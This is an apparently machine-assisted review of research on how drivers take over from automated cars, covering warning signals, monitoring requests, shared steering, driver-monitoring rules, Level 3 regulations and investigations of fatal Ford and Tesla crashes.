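Drivers differ from airline pilots in almost everything that makes pilot training effective.

| | Airline pilots | Private drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Airlines choose whom to employ | Almost any adult who passes a test |
| Instruction | Formal training and a check on each aircraft type | Usually little or none on the car's automation |
| Later checks | Recurrent simulator sessions | Rarely any |
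| Second person | A trained colleague at the controls | Often nobody, and seldom anyone who can take over |
| Time when automation fails | Often tens of seconds or minutes, but less near the ground | Often less than 10 seconds |

Pilots differ from drivers more in instruction than in experience. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year at an average of 50 km/h would match the flying hours of the pilots studied by Landman and colleagues in about 28 years, but few of the driving hours would include any instruction.

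Airlines can also add new lessons to the recurrent training their pilots already do. *Startle Effect Management*, a study for the European aviation regulator EASA, describes training in which 40 KLM pilots learned a technique for handling startle and surprise. The training was designed to fit the time and simulators of a normal recurrent session. A country that wanted to give 50 million drivers similar training for two hours a year each would need about 50,000 simulators, each in use for 2,000 hours a year.

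Professional test drivers show that the airline approach can work in cars when the driver has an employer. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best-practice guide (AVSC, 2019) covers how companies should select, train and oversee the people who supervise their test vehicles, including what to do before and after each shift. Taxi and delivery firms could copy much of this, but private owners have no one to check on them.

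Even a well-trained driver may have too little time to use some of the skills pilots learn. The pilots in Landman and colleagues' study needed over 20 seconds on average to identify a failed engine. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 700 metres in that time, three times as far as it travels in a 7-second takeover window. Drivers can therefore rarely work out what has gone wrong after an urgent request to take over. They can use this skill earlier, for example when a Level 2 driver sees roadworks ahead and has to decide whether the car can handle them.

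That is where varied practice should help most. A course could mix roadworks, faded markings and stationary vehicles with harmless scenes that look similar, without telling drivers which to expect. It could also make the automation fail in several ways, so that drivers do not learn to distrust only one function. Researchers should then test drivers on situations the course left out. Landman and colleagues tested people this way, but most of the driver experiments did not.

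Carmakers should be more cautious about what they expect of drivers than Boeing was with pilots. Even a good training course will not reach everyone who borrows or rents the car. A manufacturer that relies on drivers to take over should therefore test its design on untrained people, and the tests should include every warning that a real failure would set off.

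## Warnings, displays and shared control that help drivers take over

A carmaker that cannot count on trained drivers can design the car to give them some of the help they need. The car can keep drivers informed while the automation is working, warn them early that they may have to take over, and make the takeover request hard to miss. It can then guide them towards a safe manoeuvre and keep helping with steering or braking.

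### Keeping the driver informed

A car can help drivers before anything goes wrong by continuously showing how well its automation is working, for example with a bar of lights on the dashboard. *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reviews several experiments with such displays. In one, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers a symbol whenever the automation was uncertain, such as when the vehicle ahead was driving between two lanes. The car never issued a takeover request. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol intervened with more time left before a collision than drivers without it.

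Lu and colleagues note, however, that drivers may ignore a continuous display when they want to do something else, and that if they do watch it, they lose some of the freedom that automation is supposed to give them.

False alarms are hard to avoid when real trouble is rare. Suppose real trouble comes once in 1,000 minutes of driving, and the display flags 95% of real trouble but also 2% of trouble-free minutes. In 1,000 minutes it will raise about 20 false flags and one true one, so only about one flag in 22 is real. Drivers who learn this will stop looking at the display. Tijerina and colleagues, cited by Lu and colleagues, observed this "cry wolf" effect when a car often signaled uncertainty but no response was needed.

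Vibrations can inform drivers without requiring them to look at a display. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) explores vibrations that tell drivers about road conditions while they are busy with another task. *Haptic Icons* describes vibration patterns that announce a change of driving mode. The researchers refined these patterns in a simulator, then tried them in a moving simulator with realistic noise and shaking. Drivers rated some patterns as giving them a better sense of the situation than ordinary sounds did, but their ratings are weaker evidence than what they do when the automation fails.

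### Early notice that a takeover may be coming

A monitoring request is a prompt for the driver to watch the road but not yet take control. The car issues it where trouble is likely, and for a few seconds the driver supervises a Level 3 car as if it were a Level 2 car. Lu and colleagues tested these requests in a simulator and analysed the results of 38 drivers, who played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while the car drove through a town at 50 km/h.

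Each drive included five zebra crossings, and at two of them pedestrians stepped out from behind a bus stop or a truck. On one drive, the car's only warning was a takeover request 5 seconds before it would have hit the pedestrians. On another, it also said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before every crossing.

| Measure | Takeover request only | Monitoring request first |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | 2.64 s after the takeover request | 0.38 s before it |
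| Start of braking after the takeover request | 2.30 s | 1.86 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.56 s | 2.83 s |
| Workload, out of 100 | 26.5 | 20.6 |

Drivers' hands reached the wheel three seconds sooner, but they started braking only 0.44 seconds sooner, which is about 6 metres at that speed. Their braking was not significantly gentler. Drivers therefore spent most of the extra time getting ready and watching, and gained only a little extra distance from the pedestrians.

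The comparison is also uneven because drivers had 12 seconds' notice before one group of takeovers and 5 before the other. A plain takeover request at 12 seconds might have helped as much, but it would have made drivers take over at every crossing, including the three in five where nobody was there. With the monitoring request, drivers braked needlessly at only 1 of 114 such crossings. They went back to their games afterwards, and between crossings they watched the road hardly more than on the other drive (18% of the time, compared with 16%).

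A final drive tested whether people had come to depend on the takeover request. The car asked them to monitor, pedestrians stepped out, and no takeover request followed. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and all three said afterwards that they had been relying on the request. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%, but Victor and colleagues saw the same failure on Volvo's test track. Drivers had also rated the system with monitoring requests as more trustworthy, but that added trust is a benefit only if the takeover request always comes.

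The car would trigger these requests from a map and its own position, so it could warn drivers about crossings, junctions and known roadworks, but not about a lorry that has just shed its load. On real roads, far fewer than two crossings in five would need a takeover, so drivers might soon start ignoring the "Please monitor" message.

With a two-stage warning, the driver always has to take over in the end. The first stage gives the driver time to prepare, and the second is the instruction to take over. Ma, Zhang and colleagues compared two-stage with single-stage warnings in a simulator with 32 people, who played Tetris for part of the drive. With two-stage warnings, drivers understood the situation better, showed less physical stress, took over better and liked the system more.

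Planned handoffs leave time for longer sequences of messages. *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* notes that researchers have recommended up to 60 seconds' notice, but that this much notice can make it hard for drivers to judge how urgent the situation is. Staged messages are meant to fix this by becoming more urgent as the time runs out.

*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) reports an experiment at motorway exits, again with 32 people, in which the car gave information, then a warning and finally a command. With this sequence, drivers looked back at the road sooner, took over faster and had a lower workload than with a single request. It helped most with drivers who waited for the command before responding. This is the most encouraging result because the slowest takeovers cause most of the danger. However, motorway exits are among the easiest situations a driver could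 face.

### Sound, light and vibration

Most research on the request itself asks which sense it should reach. *The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers’ Response Time* (2025) pools 60 articles published up to 2021. It expresses each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average response times divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{t}_1 - \bar{t}_2}{s}$$

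By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A positive value means the option named first in the table was faster.

| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound or no warning | 0.98 | 0.34 to 1.61 |
| Vibration or no warning | 0.77 | 0.22 to 1.32 |
| Visual warning or no warning | 0.83 | −0.50 to 2.16 |
| Vibration or visual warning | 0.74 | 0.11 to 1.37 |
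| Vibration or sound | 0.11 | −0.40 to 0.61 |
| All three or sound with vibration | 0.26 | −0.25 to 0.77 |

Sound with vibration also worked better than either alone. Vibration may be the best single signal, according to the article, but its estimated advantage over sound is close to zero, and sound could easily be better. Visual warnings had about as large an average effect as vibration, but the interval is so wide that the true effect could be almost anything, so the figures don't show that visual warnings are useless. The pooled experiments also include collision and lane-departure warnings in ordinary driving, where the driver is already looking at the road, and a dashboard symbol should work less well for someone who is watching a film.

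*Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 19 studies, covers only takeover requests. It finds that vibration generally works better than visual signals, particularly when the driver's other task is visual, and that adding other signals to vibration can help further. Drivers often responded faster to vibration at the hands than in the seat. This advantage is hard to use in Level 3 cars, because drivers feel a vibrating steering wheel only if they are already holding it.

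Huang and Pitts (2021) measured such differences in seconds in *Takeover requests for automated driving*. In their study, 24 students rode in a simulated Level 3 car at 60 mph and played a spot-the-difference game until roadworks blocked the lane. The takeover request was a yellow circle drawn on the road scene, a beep in a headset, a vibrating belt around the waist, or some combination of these. Drivers then had 4 or 7 seconds to move into whichever neighbouring lane had more room.

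| Request | Takeover time | Start of lane change | Usefulness (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 1.90 s | 3.08 s | −0.15 |
| Sound | 2.00 s | 3.09 s | 0.52 |
| Visual and sound | 1.81 s | 2.96 s | 0.69 |
| Vibration | 1.71 s | 2.88 s | 1.01 |
| Sound and vibration | 1.71 s | 2.80 s | 1.31 |
| Visual and vibration | 1.63 s | 2.77 s | 1.01 |
| All three | 1.63 s | 2.75 s | 1.50 |

On average, requests with vibration led to a takeover 0.23 seconds sooner than those without, or about 6 metres sooner at 60 mph. Drivers kept this lead until they changed lanes, but the type of signal made no significant difference to how violently they manoeuvred. Ratings of how pleasant the signals were did not differ significantly either, so vibration did not obviously annoy drivers more, at least in a session of about 75 minutes.

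The time budget did affect handling, with maximum acceleration falling from 11.2 to 10.7 m/s² when drivers had 7 seconds instead of 4. Both figures exceed what ordinary tyres can manage, probably because Huang and Pitts combined each driver's hardest braking with their strongest sideways acceleration, even if the two happened at different moments. The measure can still be used to rank the conditions, but not to estimate the force on the driver.

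These drivers had practised with every signal for 10 minutes and then received a request about every two minutes, 28 in all. Vibration is also easier to feel from a belt worn against the body than from a car seat through a winter coat. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, drivers responded more slowly to seat vibration alone than to sound with a visual signal, the reverse of what Huang and Pitts found.

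In Yoon and colleagues' data, averaged over drivers who were on the phone and drivers watching a video, the mean takeover time was 2.37 seconds with single signals and 2.06 seconds with combined signals. The average standard deviation also fell, from 1.24 to 0.98 seconds. In the earlier example of a car at 120 km/h, the driver had to start braking within 4.9 seconds. If takeover times follow a lognormal curve, the share of responses later than that would fall from about 4% to under 2%. An average gain of 0.3 seconds could therefore remove more than half of the dangerously late responses. This calculation is only an illustration, because the differences were statistically clear only for the visual signal alone, according to the 2025 meta-analysis.

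Yang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Effects of Modalities of Takeover Request*, tested how drivers of a simulated car responded to takeover requests 5 or 7 seconds before an obstacle, in simple or complex traffic. The requests used either sound alone or sound with a visual signal. Adding the visual signal had no effect by itself. The risks of drifting sideways and of hitting something ahead fell significantly only when drivers had both the visual signal and 7 seconds.

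It is plausible that a display helps only people who have time to look at it, but this finding needs repeating. It rests on two interactions, with p-values of 0.031 and 0.011. The researchers analysed 11 measures, and three factors with all their combinations allow seven tests per measure, or 77 in total. About four of those would look significant by chance.

The amount of notice drivers need depends on more than the takeover time. When Liang and colleagues subtracted average takeover times from the time budgets that researchers had recommended, about 6 seconds remained. This suggests that drivers need more than twice as long to understand the scene and manoeuvre as they do to take their first action.

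### Smell as an extra signal

Smell is the least conventional warning channel. In an exploratory study, *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people sat through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving before each takeover request. Every request was a beep, and in some trials an experimenter also sprayed peppermint, either with the beep or three seconds before it.

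| Arrangement | Trials | Average takeover time | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 12 | 3.78 s | 6 |
| Peppermint with the beep | 13 | 3.18 s | 7 |
| Peppermint three seconds earlier | 8 | 2.12 s | 3 |

The experiment cannot show that early peppermint helped, although it had the best results. Technical faults left only 33 of the 54 planned trials. Each arrangement also had its own driving scenario, so the scenarios may explain the differences. Only two of the eight people who got the early spray remembered smelling anything, which makes the scent an unlikely cause of their quick responses. The average takeover times come from even fewer trials, only six with early peppermint.

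In a pilot test, people noticed the scent about three seconds after the spray, by which time a car at 90 km/h has travelled 75 metres. Smell is therefore too slow for an urgent takeover request, and it lingers in the cabin. It might suit an early notice for drowsy drivers. Wang and colleagues mention a 60-person study by Tang and colleagues that combined peppermint scent with sound and vibration for people waking from light sleep.

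### Showing the way and explaining the reason

A takeover request can also indicate a direction, either the side drivers should move to or the side where the danger is. Huang and Pitts tested both, telling drivers beforehand which one they would get. Drivers took over 0.045 seconds sooner with signals on the safe side than with signals on the danger side, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nor did the choice of side significantly affect when drivers changed lanes or how forcefully they manoeuvred. Even so, 92% of the drivers preferred signals on the safe side.

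The difference was larger for the yellow circle alone. Drivers took over after 1.80 seconds when it marked the lane to use and 1.99 seconds when it marked the lane to avoid. This modestly favors displays that highlight an escape route instead of the hazard. In the earlier experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues that Huang and Pitts describe, nobody told the drivers that the signals had a direction, and the direction made no difference. Drivers may therefore need a short lesson before an arrow or a buzz on one side helps them.

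The signals in Huang and Pitts's simulator always indicated the correct direction. A real car may recommend a lane without detecting a motorcycle in it, and a driver with four seconds has little chance to check. Some engineering students in Bahner and colleagues' study carried out the wrong repair when their aid gave a false diagnosis, even though they could check it.

Giving the reason for a takeover ought to shorten the driver's search for the hazard, but reading it takes time. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a five-word message takes 1.2 seconds to read, and a car at 120 km/h travels 40 metres in that time. Text may also interfere with the takeover. Huang and Pitts cite an experiment by Roche and colleagues in which drivers changed lanes more steadily after a spoken request alone than after speech with text. Long explanations belong in the early notice, and the urgent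 request should use only a word or two that the driver can take in while looking at the road.

### Spoken handovers

When there is a minute to spare, the car could brief the driver as one nurse or control-room operator briefs the next. Clark, Stanton and Revell, in *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, studied this without any automation. They fitted a simulator with two steering wheels and had 20 pairs of strangers pass control of the car back and forth, with one person standing in for the automation. Each pair tried four methods:

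- The outgoing driver read a checklist of hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and next action, and the other repeated each item.
- The outgoing driver turned the same checklist into questions, such as what was in the left lane.
- The incoming driver asked whatever seemed useful.
- A 60-second countdown ran with no briefing at all.

Drivers found both checklists more work and less usable than the open questions or the countdown. Nine of the 40 found repeating the items frustrating. The countdown was easy, but eight called it unsafe and seven stressful. Open questions were the best option overall because drivers could get the information they wanted without hearing the rest.

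The briefings did not clearly improve the driving. Sideways movement in the first five seconds differed between some of the spoken methods, but none differed significantly from the countdown. However, both people had been watching the same road throughout, so the incoming driver had much less to catch up on than someone who had been reading. The experiment is weaker evidence about safety than about what annoys people.

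It also found that, before trying the methods, pairs who could hand over as they liked volunteered no information beyond a notice and a confirmation in 85% of cases. Afterwards this fell to 30%. Practising good handovers changed what drivers did even without a script, which suggests that a spoken interface could teach a routine as well as give information.

### Sharing the wheel

In all these methods, the driver still gets control at one moment. Shared control can spread the transfer over several seconds by letting the weights on the two steering inputs shift with time:

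$$u(t) = w(t)\,u_d(t) + [1 - w(t)]\,u_a(t)$$

Here $w$ is the driver's share of control, and $u_d$ and $u_a$ are again the inputs of the driver and the automation. The driver's share jumps from 0 to 1 in an abrupt transfer and rises steadily in a gradual one, for example as $w = t/T$ over $T$ seconds.

Transferring control gradually protects against overreaction. Suppose a startled driver turns the wheel 20 degrees when 4 would be right, one second into a four-second transfer. The driver then has a quarter of the steering control. If the automation's command is the correct 4 degrees, the combined command is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 8 degrees, and the car swerves far less sharply than it would at 20.

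But the same sum works against a driver who is right. If 20 degrees is what it takes to miss a barrier that the automation has not detected, and the automation is steering straight ahead, the car gets only 5 degrees. The delay can be calculated. Say the driver asks for a steady sideways acceleration $a$ of 4 m/s² and must move 2 metres across to clear an obstacle. With full control at once, the sideways distance is

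$$y = \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2$$

and the car is clear after 1 second. If control passes over gradually in $T$ = 2 seconds and the automation adds no steering of its own, the distance is

$$y = \frac{a t^3}{6T}$$

and the car needs 1.8 seconds. At 120 km/h the extra 0.8 seconds is 27 metres, several times the distance that a vibrating belt saves. An automation that actively held its lane would make the delay longer.

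Averaging the driver's and the automation's steering also fails when there are two good ways around an obstacle. If the driver steers left and the automation steers right, and each has half the control, the car drives straight into the obstacle.

When the driver and the automation both control the same steering wheel, they can also steer in opposite directions. If the driver and the motor push equally hard, the wheel stays still. If the automation then disengages, the driver's full force suddenly turns the wheel and the car lurches. Such a conflict can end in a crash, as it did with the Cyclone, whose crew were overriding an automatic function that stayed engaged.

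One remedy is to base the driver's share of control on how hard they push rather than on elapsed time, so that a firm push gives them full control immediately. But a firm push may be either a well-judged swerve or a startled jerk, and the car cannot easily distinguish the two. Slow transfers therefore seem best suited to planned handoffs on a clear road, where there is nothing to swerve around and the main risk is a sudden release.

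These are calculations, not test results, and the main interface experiments cannot confirm or refute them because both transferred control abruptly. In Huang and Pitts's experiment, drivers switched the automation off by pressing the brake, and in Lu and colleagues', the simulated car switched it off as soon as it issued the takeover request.

### Splitting the task and helping afterwards

The driver and the automation can avoid competing for the steering wheel if the car handles a different task, such as braking. Suppose the car starts to brake gently, at 2 m/s², when it issues the takeover request, while the driver gets ready to steer. At 120 km/h, an obstacle 7 seconds ahead is 233 metres away. With gentle braking, the car takes 10 seconds to reach it and arrives at 48 km/h. The three extra seconds would also give slow drivers a better chance of acting in time. But braking puts the driver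 behind at risk, because a car that slows on a motorway for no visible reason can cause a crash, and every false alarm would repeat that risk.

The car could keep helping after the driver takes over. Drivers can put their hands back on the wheel sooner than they can regain their attention, so the car might keep emergency braking and blind-spot warnings active, or keep steering gently towards the lane. Huang and Pitts suggest using vibration patterns to tell drivers where neighbouring vehicles are and how fast they are moving. The signals they tested lasted one second and had no measurable effect on the manoeuvre that followed. This is a reason to try longer-lasting help, but it doesn't show that such help works.

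After the crossing, some drivers in Lu and colleagues' study looked from the road to the instruments, perhaps to check their speed or whether the automation was back on. A spoken or tactile signal confirming whether the person or the automation is in control could also help, by making that glance unnecessary.

### Ranking the methods and comparing them with training

The ranking reflects how well experiments support each method, not how much it might eventually achieve.

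| Method | Evidence | What improved | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound or vibration in the request, preferably together | Two meta-analyses and many simulator experiments | Response speed, by 0.2 to 0.3 s in typical comparisons, but not clearly handling | Vibration must reach the body |
| 2. A longer time budget | Several simulator experiments | Gentler manoeuvres and more time to collision | Very early requests can look like false alarms |
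| 3. Monitoring request | One direct comparison with 38 drivers | Braking 0.44 s sooner, time to collision 0.27 s longer | 3 of 38 crashed when no takeover request followed |
| 4. Warnings in two or three stages | Two simulator experiments with 32 people each | Awareness, takeover performance and acceptance | Long notice can hide the urgency |
| 5. Continuous display of uncertainty | Several simulator experiments with different designs | Readiness when the automation fails | Distraction, neglect and false alarms |
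| 6. Signals that point the way | A few experiments with conflicting results | At most a few hundredths of a second on average | Drivers may follow a wrong signal |
| 7. Spoken handover | One experiment between human drivers | More information exchanged, but no clear gain in steering | Workload and annoyance |
| 8. Smell with sound | 33 trials without a fair comparison | Nothing established | Slow to arrive and slow to clear |
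| 9. Gradual transfer of steering | Calculation, plus a helicopter accident as a warning | Should soften overreactions | Delays a correct swerve, and driver and automation may fight |

None of these experiments directly compares interface design with training. Huang and Pitts, like Lu and colleagues, gave everyone the same practice and varied only what the car did. DeGuzman and Donmez gave every group the same reminders and varied only the lessons.

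Vibration saved about 0.23 seconds and a monitoring request 0.44, while lessons on knowledge and attitude saved novice Chinese drivers 0.85. These figures can't be compared reliably, because the novices drove at more than twice the speed of Lu and colleagues' drivers, and some of their gain probably came from looking up more often before the takeover request. A monitoring request prompts the same watchfulness only when it is issued, which leaves the driver freer the rest of the time.

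Training and interface design can also change each other's effects. Drivers have to learn what a signal on the left means before it can guide them, and a reassuring interface may undo training to stay wary. A fair test would randomly assign people to receive training, a better interface, both or neither. It should end with a hazard that the car gives no warning about, because in that situation three drivers in the study by Lu and colleagues watched pedestrians step out and waited for instructions from the car.

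## Cars that still need their driver: monitoring, fallback and the road record

The three drivers who hit the pedestrians would have passed as ready to take over if the car had checked only their eyes and hands. Carmakers still rely on such checks because a car cannot observe what a driver understands or intends. It can only measure outward signs and respond when they look wrong.

### What the car can observe

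The oldest method of monitoring drivers uses a sensor in the steering system to detect the small turning forces that a hand puts on the wheel. A relaxed hand may apply too little force to detect, and a weight hung on the wheel can produce a similar force to a hand. Some cars instead have a steering wheel rim that senses touch. Neither method shows where the driver is looking, so many newer cars add a camera that tracks the eyes and head.

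Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, monitors the driver using both steering force and a camera. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that in the mode that requires hands on the wheel, a visual warning appears after 15 seconds without steering force. In both this mode and the hands-free mode, the first distraction alert comes once the driver has looked away from the road for more than 5 continuous seconds. At 120 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in 5 seconds.

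Even a brief glance at the road resets the timer. If half a second is enough, a driver who looks at a screen for 4.5 seconds, at the road for 0.5, and back at the screen can spend 90% of the time looking away and never receive an alert. A better monitor would add up the glances:

$$D = \frac{\text{time spent looking away in the last } W \text{ seconds}}{W}$$

With $W$ = 20 seconds, this driver scores 0.9, while one who checks a mirror for one second in every ten scores 0.1. The NTSB recommended that Ford detect accumulated short distractions in this way. The limit is hard to set because a driver preparing to change lanes has good reasons to look away from the road ahead.

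The camera also measures where the driver's eyes are pointed, but not what they are focused on. The NTSB found that Ford's system did not distinguish between watching the road and looking at a phone held in front of it. Ford also did not design the system to detect drowsiness or alcohol impairment.

If the driver ignores the first alert, most systems escalate, typically from a symbol to a sound or vibration and then to slowing the car. Because the alerts start mild, an attentive driver who has only relaxed their grip can avoid the stronger ones. But a driver can silence most alerts with a nudge of the wheel or a quick glance, which shows only that they noticed the alert. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial-automation systems and judged 11 poor.

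### Estimating readiness from the body

Heartbeat, breathing, sweating and eye movements change when people are under strain, so they might show how ready a driver is before a request to take over comes. Wang, Wang and colleagues examined this in *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, with 42 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. The drivers either had no extra task or had to count backwards, remember sequences or work out directions, giving their answers aloud. Each driver received 21 takeover requests, which came 10 seconds before a motorway exit, a crash site or fog.

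Sensors recorded the two minutes before each takeover request. After each takeover, the drivers rated how high their workload had been and how much they had trusted the automation before it. The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates chains of association among many variables at once.

The body and eye measures were linked to takeover time and quality only through workload and trust. Drivers with a higher workload or more trust took over more slowly, though those with more trust also took over more smoothly. Trust was fairly safe in this experiment because a takeover request always came. On Volvo's test track, where no request came, the drivers who hit the rubbish bag were the more trusting ones.

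The links were also very weak. Eye activity had the strongest link with takeover time, but an increase of one standard deviation in eye activity was associated with a takeover only 0.056 standard deviations slower. If individual takeover times had a standard deviation of one second, the delay would be about a twentieth of a second, in which a car at 110 km/h travels less than two metres. The model is somewhat shaky, since one of its six measures of fit missed the paper's own threshold for an acceptable result. Because all the tasks were mental, the experiment provides little evidence about drivers who are holding a phone or watching a film.

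Another approach is to predict takeover time from a driver's characteristics. Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, tried this with data from the 57 people who had steered around a simulated motorway crash. They compared 13 characteristics, including age, skill, driving style and trust, with spare capacity (capability minus task demands). Adding the 13 characteristics to a model that already included spare capacity did not make its predictions significantly more accurate.

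A driver's state at the moment of the takeover request therefore seems to matter more than their profile. But the researchers measured spare capacity with a questionnaire after each takeover, so a car could not use that measure to decide when to hand over control. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that body sensors are a poor substitute.

A model can also have high overall accuracy but miss the long takeovers. Liang and colleagues cite a model by Pakdamanian and colleagues that sorted takeover times into short, medium and long (over 7 seconds) with 93% accuracy. If only 4% of takeovers were long, a model that missed all of them could still be 96% accurate. A useful test would report how many of the long takeovers a model identifies.

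### Fitting the time budget to the driver

Even an imperfect estimate could help if the car used it to decide how early to ask the driver to take over. In her doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) argues against giving every driver the same amount of time to take over, such as the ten seconds that Mercedes allows on the road, because takeover times vary so widely.

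A simple way to set an individual budget would be

$$B = \hat{T} + z\sigma + M$$

where $\hat{T}$ is the predicted takeover time, $\sigma$ the typical error of the prediction, $z$ a safety factor, and $M$ the time needed to understand the scene and manoeuvre. Take $M$ as 6 seconds, roughly what remained when takeover times were subtracted from recommended budgets, with $\sigma$ = 0.8 and $z$ = 2. An alert driver with a predicted time of 2 seconds would get 9.6 seconds, and a distracted one with a predicted time of 5 would get 12.6.

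To give the driver three more seconds at 120 km/h, the car has to identify the problem 100 metres earlier. Like monitoring requests, this works only for problems the car can predict, and Liang limits adaptive time budgets to planned, less urgent takeovers. In a sudden emergency, the car has to protect its occupants without waiting for the driver.

### When nobody takes over

UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, has set rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems on motorways since 2021. It initially capped their speed at 60 km/h, but an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The car must have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If it has not, it must alert the driver, and if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it must issue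 a takeover request.

If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, generally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The distance from the request to standstill is then at least

$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}$$

which is about 200 metres at 60 km/h and 520 at 130. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted stretch of road, the car must make its request early enough to stop before reaching it. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself, whether or not the driver has responded.

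Together, these intervals mean that a driver who falls asleep just after giving two signs of life could travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before the manoeuvre begins. This delay is tolerable only because the automation is still driving competently. The regulation requires a different kind of safety from that of a Level 2 system, where nobody is watching for what the automation misses if the driver is unresponsive.

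China has now written similar principles into a compulsory standard, GB 44721-2026, published on 4 August 2026 and due to apply from 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, but not automated parking, according to the Beijing Business Today report *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026). Level 3 systems must monitor the driver's ability to take over. The standard also specifies when a car must start a minimal-risk manoeuvre and how to carry it out.

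The automation must drive at least as safely as a qualified, attentive driver. Inspectors will examine the manufacturer's safety organisation and its evidence for each system, and independent laboratories will run tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Manufacturers must also explain the system's limits and the user's changing role, for example on the car's display.

However, stopping is not always safe. Other cars' automation may fail to detect a car stopped in a motorway lane at night, as two crashes involving Fords show.

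### What investigators found in the Ford crashes

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 74.7 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, when a car ahead swerved out of the lane to avoid a stationary Honda. The Ford hit the Honda and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in the same mode hit two stationary cars at 72.4 mph, where roadworks had lowered the limit to 45 mph, and killed both drivers. Neither Ford's data showed any braking or steering by the driver or the automation before impact.

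The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and overreliance on the automation. The Ford's driver had repeatedly looked away from the road, with only minimal glances back. The NTSB also named the automation's failure to detect the stationary Honda as a contributing cause. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone, and the NTSB named Ford's weak control of speed as a contributing cause.

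Neither driver could rely on a takeover request. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for vehicles it has not detected moving, because its engineers wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. Yet the hands-free mode works up to 80 mph. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of its separate emergency braking system to respond to a stationary car in such conditions. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph restriction, so even a driver who had studied it would not have known.

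David Shepardson reported that Ford noted one of the drivers was drunk and said it would seriously consider the recommendations. That driver's drinking doesn't explain the San Antonio crash. Drunk use of the system is also foreseeable, since its convenience may appeal most to the people least fit to supervise it. The NTSB wants monitoring that counters driver disengagement and misuse, and alcohol detection in all new vehicles.

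### Tesla and handoffs that drivers start

The NTSB had reached a similar conclusion about Tesla's Autopilot in 2020, after a fatal crash in Mountain View, California. The car steered towards a barrier while its driver was probably playing a game on a phone, and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, described 467 of the Autopilot crashes it had examined, including 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle. In more than half of the crashes with enough data to tell, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact.

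NHTSA found that in 111 of the 467 crashes, drivers had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering, for example by moving the wheel, and the car left the road. Because these drivers had taken over without realising it, more time or a louder takeover request would not have helped them, but a clear signal that they now had to steer might have.

A driver can also take control of only the car's speed. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, on a street in Katy, Texas, with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right. The car went straight on and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a person inside. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports, in preliminary findings from July 2026, that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator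 all the way down.

The driver of a Tesla that hit a Texas house said the car was in self-driving mode, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), and police arrested him for manslaughter. He had told them that he passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, although The Next Web writes that it blamed the driver rather than the software. The released data do not establish whether he pressed the accelerator deliberately, by mistake or because of a medical problem.

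Whatever the reason, the driver started this handoff, and it failed. Monitoring usually checks whether drivers are fit to take over when the car prompts them. A car could run the same check when a driver intervenes, and treat full acceleration towards a house as a possible mistake. It would need to do so cautiously, because a driver may need to accelerate hard to escape a collision, and a car that doesn't respond to its driver can also be deadly.

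Supervised systems also depend on the car detecting when its sensors are impaired. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). It identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the system alerted the driver to its impaired vision only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

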